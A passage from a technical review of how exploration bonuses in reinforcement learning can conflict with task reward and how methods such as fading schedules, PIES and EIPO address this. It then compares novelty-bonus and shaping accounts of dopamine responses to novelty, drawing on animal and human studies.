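When the bonus conflicts with the task, the simplest remedy is to reduce β to zero on a schedule. This restores the task objective, but it doesn't give the agent experience it never collected.

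Suppose the screen's weighted bonus starts at 0.05 per step and falls linearly to zero. Watching the screen remains the best policy until the bonus drops below 0.0091, 82% of the way through the schedule, when going to the goal becomes better. If training stops at that point, the agent may still be watching. A faster schedule solves this problem, but it may remove the bonus before an agent in a harder environment has found any task reward.

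The best speed for fading out a bonus differs between tasks. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) fades an extra reward based on an expert's behaviour in simulated walking tasks. Slow fading worked better for the Walker2d and Ant robots, and fast fading for HalfCheetah, where the expert was much weaker. The speeds were chosen using what was known about the experts, and a designer who adds a novelty bonus to an unfamiliar task has no comparable information.

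*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) used evolutionary algorithms to search for good reward schedules. The agent received three extra rewards: one for any action that changed its own state, one for novelty, and one for being close to the goal. The search could vary the weight of each extra reward during training. The algorithm trained a new agent on each candidate schedule and kept the schedules whose agents scored best on task reward alone. With 12 candidates in each of 15 generations, a search could need 180 training runs.

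Each algorithm's best schedule then trained agents with ten random seeds. The results varied widely:

| Training | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Schedule from CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Schedule from xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Schedule from DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Schedule from L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |

In KeyCorridor, the agents with the two worst schedules never scored on seven of the ten seeds. The search had evaluated each schedule with only one seed, so it could easily select a schedule that happened to work once. Novelty was consistently the dominant extra reward early in the evolved schedules. This fits the usual advice to explore first, but the experiment doesn't isolate novelty's contribution.

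### Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping

A designer can also keep the extra reward out of the task values altogether. In PIES, the method from *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, the agent learns two sets of estimates. Q(s, a) uses only the task reward. Φ(s, a) is a second value function whose reward is minus the designer's extra reward. The agent takes the action with the highest

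Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero.

The earlier conversion failed on two actions that end the episode with task rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, where the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for the worse one. Once its estimates are accurate, the PIES agent compares 1.0 with 0.9 + 0.5ξ, so it prefers the better action when ξ is below 0.2. ξ first falls below 0.2 in the sixth episode with C = 5 and in the 42nd with C = 50.

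Q never includes the extra reward, so old bonuses can't remain in it. However, the experiments used Sarsa, a learning method that bases its estimates on the actions the agent actually takes next. The extra reward influences those actions until ξ reaches zero, so the estimates may still need to adjust afterward. From then on, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner and converges to the optimal policy under the usual conditions, which include enough exploration.

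The researchers tested this in a 2 × 2 grid with a reward at the goal. PIES found the optimal policy even when the extra reward pointed away from the goal (bad advice), and when it pointed towards the goal (good advice), PIES learned faster than an agent without it. Across values of C from 5 to 50, the fastest schedule was best with bad advice and the slowest with good advice, so the designer would need to know in advance which kind it was. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism of fixed schedules, which can waste samples on bad advice and withdraw good advice too soon. The PIES agent in Montezuma's Revenge, whose score fell as its bonus disappeared, may have lost the bonus too soon.

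### Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization

Chen and colleagues replace the schedule with a constraint. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), starts from this problem:

maximise J_mixed(π), subject to J_task(π) = max over π′ of J_task(π′).

Only task-optimal policies satisfy the constraint, so the bonus can only affect which of them is selected. In the room with the noisy screen, the only optimal behaviour is to walk straight to the goal, so the bonus does not change the solution. It can still help the learning algorithm find that solution.

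The designer doesn't know the highest achievable task return, so EIPO trains two policies. A mixed policy π_M learns from task reward and bonus, while a task policy π_T stands in for the unknown optimum. The constraint becomes a penalty with a multiplier α ≥ 0:

J_mixed(π_M) + α · [ J_task(π_M) − J_task(π_T) ].

The mixed policy's reward at each step is then (1 + α)r + βb, so a larger α makes the bonus less important relative to the task. The algorithm raises α when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task policy, and lowers it when the mixed policy earns more. If the noisy screen gives 0.02 per step, watching is worth 2 and the goal is worth 0.914(1 + α), so the goal is the better choice once α exceeds 1.19.

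Training alternates between two stages. In one, the mixed policy acts and the task policy learns from the resulting data. In the other, the task policy acts and the mixed policy learns. The algorithm switches stages when the current objective stops improving, because switching at every iteration hurt performance. It updates α each time the mixed policy's stage ends.

The task policy learns from α times the task reward plus γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the mixed policy's value function. The added terms are potential-based shaping with V as the potential, so they would leave the optimal task policy unchanged if the calculations were exact and α were above zero.

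The exact constraint preserves optimality, but the practical algorithm only approximates it. Each stage uses data from one policy to estimate the return of the other. This is reliable only if the two behave similarly, so the algorithm limits how much it relies on actions where they differ. The task policy may also be far from optimal. If neither policy has found the goal, both have a task return of zero, so the constraint appears satisfied and the algorithm does not raise α.

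### The corridor and 61 Atari games

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in their small map with distracting dots. The agent saw only the 5 × 5 pixels around it and received a reward of 1 for each step it spent at the goal, which was at the top, while the dots lay in a corridor at the bottom. On average over five runs, EIPO avoided the distraction that held back the ordinary RND agent and did slightly better than an agent trained on task reward alone. The researchers suggest that this last difference arose because the agent without a bonus sometimes failed to find the goal.

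The multiplier α changed as intended. It fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, which gave the bonus more influence, and levelled off as the agent found the task reward. After about a million steps, α rose, and so did the task return.

They then compared methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method and game. All agents used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. They measured the probability that one method scores higher than another across the games. Any intervals given here are 95% confidence intervals.

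| Comparison | Probability that the first method scores higher |
|---|---|
| RND against task reward only | 0.49 (0.46–0.52) |
| EIPO with RND against task reward only | 0.65 (0.62–0.67) |
| EIPO with RND against linearly fading RND | 0.59 |

An ordinary RND bonus was thus about as likely to lower a score as to raise it, much as Ali Taïga and colleagues had found with a different learning algorithm. Fading the bonus linearly improved scores, and EIPO improved them more. Part of EIPO's advantage over ordinary RND may come from rescaling the task reward, which by itself slightly improved RND's scores. The fading version used the same rescaling, so comparing EIPO with it is fairer.

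EIPO achieved this while still benefiting from exploration. On the games where RND beat training on task reward alone, EIPO's average score relative to ordinary PPO was 436, against 385 for RND and 384 for fading RND. The confidence intervals were very wide and overlapped, so these figures show only that EIPO kept RND's benefits.

In most games α rose during training, which matches a schedule that fades the bonus. In some it fell, including Carnival, where the agent's score jumped late in training as the bonus became more important. No schedule that only reduces the bonus could have reproduced that. EIPO was less consistent with ICM than with RND, which may be because the ICM runs used the same starting value and step size for α as the RND runs. The probabilities also don't measure how close any agent came to the best possible score.

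### Using the agent's own record

*Constrained Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) avoids the separate task policy by comparing the agent's current task return with its best so far. If the current return is lower, a multiplier λ grows and the bonus weight, 1/λ capped at 1, shrinks.

In four simulated tasks with sparse rewards, agents with a constant bonus weight of 1 earned normalised scores of 0.27, 0.74, 0.18 and 0.01, while agents with the adaptive weight earned 1, 0.97, 1 and 1. In a maze, agents with a constant or linearly fading weight sometimes reached the target early in training but later stopped reaching it as they pursued the bonus. This decline is better evidence of a conflict between the bonus and the task than a low final score alone, because the agents had already begun to succeed.

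The record can't exceed the return of the best policy the agent has tried. An agent that has never scored can match its record of zero while ignoring the task, and one that has found a mediocre strategy has to match only that strategy's return. This constraint therefore permits policies that aren't optimal for the task, which EIPO's exact constraint does not.

Oh and colleagues also set the bonus weight, β, according to performance. In their teams of agents, β falls along an S-shaped curve from β_max to β_min as a running average of the team's return rises. Their full method, which also reduces the bonus for agents with noisy novelty signals, had or tied for the highest return on all seven benchmarks. They prove that β converges under certain conditions, but β_min is above zero, so the final objective still contains a bonus if the novelty reward persists. A team that scores badly because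 of the bonus would also keep a high β, because β falls only as the return rises.

### Judging a separate task policy

The remaining option is to let one policy explore with the bonus and evaluate another that learns from task reward alone. Chen and colleagues included such a method, Decoupled-RND, in their comparison. On the games where RND had helped, Decoupled-RND scored 1.54 on average, compared with 385 for ordinary RND. Their version also pushed the exploring policy to stay close to the task policy, which may have limited its exploration, so the result may not apply to every method with separate policies. However, the task policy in any such method depends on the exploring policy's data. If the exploring policy spends all its time in front of the noisy screen, the task policy gets no data about the goal, even though it has the right objective.

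## Does dopamine's response to novelty act as a bonus or as shaping?

Many dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors. They fire more when an animal gets more reward than it expected or sees a cue that predicts reward, and less when an expected reward doesn't arrive. But some of them also respond to new sights and sounds that have never predicted reward.

Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, proposed that dopamine's extra responses to novelty make the animal explore. They borrowed two possible mechanisms from reinforcement learning, an ordinary exploration bonus (which they call a novelty bonus) and potential-based shaping. An animal with a novelty bonus may end up preferring novelty to food, whereas shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

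### A burst and a dip

In their model, the dopamine signal at time t is

δ(t) = r(t) + v(t + 1) − v(t),

where r is the reward and v is the animal's learned prediction of the reward still to come in that trial. A novelty bonus adds an amount n to r, and n shrinks as the stimulus becomes familiar. Shaping instead adds the usual difference in potentials, and new stimuli have a high potential. There is no discounting, because a trial lasts only seconds.

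Suppose an animal repeatedly hears a new tone that leads to nothing. If the novelty bonus lasts one time step of about 50 milliseconds, dopamine neurons fire a burst that shrinks from trial to trial as the bonus fades. If the bonus lasts two steps, the start of the tone comes to predict the second half of the bonus. Because this prediction lags behind the shrinking bonus, firing dips below its normal rate after the burst.

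Kakade and Dayan simulated this with a learning rate of 0.3 and a bonus that falls by 26% per trial. If the bonus starts at 1, the second half of the response first drops below baseline on the fourth trial. It is lowest on the seventh, at −0.18, when the bonus has fallen to 0.17 but the animal still predicts 0.35. After that the dip gradually disappears.

With shaping, the dip is present from the first trial. If the tone has a potential of 1, the signal rises by 1 when the tone starts and falls by 1 when the potential ends, so the two cancel. As the animal learns, its prediction for the tone drops until it offsets the potential. By the 25th trial, both the burst and the dip are gone, even though the potential hasn't changed. If the animal doesn't learn during the response, the burst and dip repeat on every trial.

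| | Novelty bonus | Shaping |
|---|---|---|
| First presentation | burst only | burst, then dip |
| Later presentations | a dip may develop, then everything fades | both fade, or both continue if learning is off |
| Final preference | may favour novelty if the bonus fades too slowly | depends only on real reward |

Kakade and Dayan warn that shaping may lose its guarantee if the potential shrinks as the stimulus becomes familiar. Devlin and Kudenko's later rule for changing potentials would preserve the guarantee, but it is unclear whether a brain would follow that rule.

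Horvitz, Stewart and Jacobs recorded a dopamine neuron in a cat while playing the cat a new tone. The neuron fired in a burst and then dipped, and it kept doing so over many repetitions. This looks like shaping with learning switched off. However, the data don't show clearly how the response developed over the first few trials, where the two accounts differ most.

### Which neurons respond to novelty

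According to *Novelty or Surprise?*, dopamine responses to unrewarded stimuli tend to disappear with repetition. Whether these responses occur, and how fast they disappear, depends on the brain region.

In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017) compared two parts of the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. They used optical fibres to measure calcium activity in dopamine neurons' axons while mice smelled new odours. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, 12 mice showed a strong response to a new odour that predicted nothing. This response was significantly smaller on presentations 6 to 10 than on the first five, and it kept falling over the 30 presentations. In the ventral striatum, the part most closely linked to reward prediction errors, 13 mice showed no significant response even to the first presentation.

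The tail signal differs from a reward prediction error in other ways too. It rose for air puffs and quiet tones as well as for water, and it didn't dip below baseline when expected water didn't arrive. It also faded more slowly when an unpleasant air puff followed the new odour than when nothing did. Menegas and colleagues conclude that novelty signals belong to a separate system, perhaps one that directs attention, and that theorists should stop treating them as a bonus inside the reward prediction error.

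This is good evidence against a simple novelty bonus in the ventral striatum, but weaker evidence against shaping there. The researchers caution that their method may capture only the sum of two signals in quick succession. A burst and a dip of equal size could therefore partly cancel out.

Dopamine in the ventral striatum does respond to other kinds of novelty. *Dopamine control of social novelty preference is constrained by an interpeduncular-tegmentum circuit* measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Release rose when a mouse first investigated an unfamiliar mouse, habituated quickly within the session, and fell further over the following days. But meeting another mouse may be rewarding in itself, so this response need not be a bonus for novelty alone.

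If novelty acts as a reward, a familiar cue that reliably leads to something new should excite dopamine neurons, just as a cue for juice does. *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking* (Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues, 2022) tested this in monkeys. Looking at some familiar pictures made a new picture appear, and looking at others made another familiar one appear. The monkeys got the same juice either way, but all four looked sooner at the pictures that led to new ones.

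The researchers recorded 32 probable dopamine neurons. As a group, they signalled reward prediction errors but didn't respond selectively to new pictures or to the cues that predicted them. Only one responded significantly more to novelty, and one significantly less. Activity in the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain, did predict novelty, and temporarily inactivating this region reduced the monkeys' novelty seeking. Evidently, monkeys can seek novelty without these dopamine neurons responding to it as a reward.

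The result doesn't distinguish shaping from a bonus, because either could have excited the neurons. Each picture was new, so the monkey had not yet learned a prediction to offset the picture's potential, and the cue could have acquired some of that potential.

Brain scans of people seem to conflict with these recordings. Wittmann, Bunzeck and colleagues (2007), in *Anticipation of novelty recruits reward system and hippocampus while promoting recollection*, found that cues predicting new images with 75% reliability activated the midbrain region where dopamine neurons are concentrated. But a scanner measures blood oxygen across the whole region, which contains other cells besides dopamine neurons.

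In another scanning study, *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, the model that best matched people's choices gave new stimuli higher starting values than familiar ones, and activity in the ventral striatum tracked the difference. The paper calls this difference a novelty bonus, but Kakade and Dayan point out that a fixed shaping bonus is equivalent to a starting value, so in their terms the finding is closer to shaping.

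### Mice that avoid a harmless object

Novelty can also repel an animal. In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (2022), Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues put a new object in an arena that mice already knew. At first, every mouse approached cautiously, keeping its tail behind it. Some then relaxed and explored the object freely, while others never did.

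Dopamine in the tail of the striatum seems to discourage mice from staying near a novel object. Among 15 mice, those with a larger dopamine response there tended to spend less time near the object. When researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that project to this region in 17 other mice, those mice spent more time near the object than 17 controls did.

Akiti and colleagues explain this with a shaping bonus for threat instead of reward. The mouse starts out expecting the object to be dangerous, and expects more danger from more conspicuous objects. Over repeated visits, it learns to expect danger on the way there, and later learns that nothing bad happens. The mouse keeps visiting and corrects its expectation unless the expected threat passes a threshold first, in which case it stays away and never finds out that it was wrong. The corridor agent with the badly chosen potential got stuck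 in the same way.

Another model in the same paper also produces this range of behaviour, so shaping isn't the only explanation that fits. In that model, the dopamine signal stands for salience, and too much salience causes avoidance. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, fitted the behaviour of 26 of the mice using a model with an exploration bonus that drains while a mouse is at the object and refills while it is away. In their model, mice also differ in how dangerous they expect the object to be and in how strongly they avoid risk.

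Nine of the 26 mice never progressed beyond cautious approach. In Shen and Dayan's model, the bonus of these mice runs down before their short visits teach them that the object is safe. The bonus then recovers enough for an occasional visit, but each visit teaches them little. The model predicts that even these mice would eventually become confident, though it might take a very long time, and the experiment was too short to test this prediction.

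The object contained no food, so the mice lost no reward by avoiding it. An animal that avoided a good feeding place for the same reason would be worse off, and its novelty bonus would have faded too early to help.

### People in a maze with a random region

A persistent novelty bonus should make people vulnerable to something like the noisy TV that distracts artificial agents. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* with a maze of 61 images. Participants clicked one of three disks below each image to move to the next. A chain of six images led to a goal, and wrong turns led to two trap images. One disk below the fourth image in the chain led to a region of 50 images. In that region, two of the three disks led to another of the 50 images at random, and the third always led back to the chain.

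The researchers told participants that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach any goal five times. But the chain led everyone to the same goal every time, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The researchers randomly assigned the three values to the goals for each person, so the goal everyone reached was worth 2 francs for 21 of the 57 participants in the analysis, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17.

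After finding a goal once, the 2-franc group searched the longest and spent the most time in the random region. It made sense for them to look for a better goal, but the region contained none, and their searches didn't get shorter over the remaining four rounds. The data were 3.7 times as likely if there was no trend as if there was one. The 4-franc group explored less, but some still spent time in the region after finding the best reward.

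Poor memory is not an obvious explanation, because 30 of the 57 participants correctly reconstructed the whole route from the traps to the last image before the goal when they drew a map afterwards. The analysis may even understate the distraction, because the researchers excluded as inattentive four people who took more than three times their group's average number of steps. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group.

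Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four learning models that differed only in what they added to the money:

- a bonus for novelty, meaning images the person had rarely seen
- a bonus for information gained about the maze
- a bonus for surprise
- no bonus, only optimistic starting values.

The novelty model fitted best overall and within each of the three groups, with information gain second. The novelty model predicted just over 40% of individual choices in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. An agent that seeks information stops seeking out the random region once it has learned how the region works, but one that seeks novelty can keep going back.

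Of the four models, the one with only optimistic starting values is closest to fixed shaping, and it fitted worse than the one with a novelty bonus. *Novelty is not surprise* had already found that novelty seeking explained human choices better than optimistic starting values in a maze without a random region. Neither comparison included a shaping potential that changes with novelty.

The winning model has about 30 parameters, and the researchers describe it as a summary of behaviour that may not reflect how people think. Participants also had to click to see each new image, which is more like scrolling through social media than watching static.

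### Why a fading response doesn't settle the question

Human choices therefore look more like the result of a novelty bonus than of fixed shaping, but these experiments didn't measure dopamine. The dopamine recordings show that novelty and reward signals are at least partly separate, and in the tail of the striatum the novelty signal seems to discourage approach. None of the recordings clearly shows whether a dip follows the burst on the first presentation, so we can't tell from them which account is right. The review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* also describes dopamine's exact role in the response to novelty as undetermined.

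A fading dopamine response does not show that an animal has learned the best behaviour for getting real reward, because a prediction error can disappear while the bonus that caused it stays the same. Suppose an animal gets a constant bonus of 0.2 each time it enters a place. On the first visit, the prediction error is 0.2. Once the animal expects the bonus, the error on arrival is zero, but the animal still overvalues the place by 0.2 and will choose it over another with food worth 0.1 more. A recording made on arrival would look the same if the bonus itself had faded.

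To detect such a bias, an experimenter has to offer a choice between novelty and a known reward after the dopamine response has faded. The 4-franc group faced a similar choice, and some members kept exploring.
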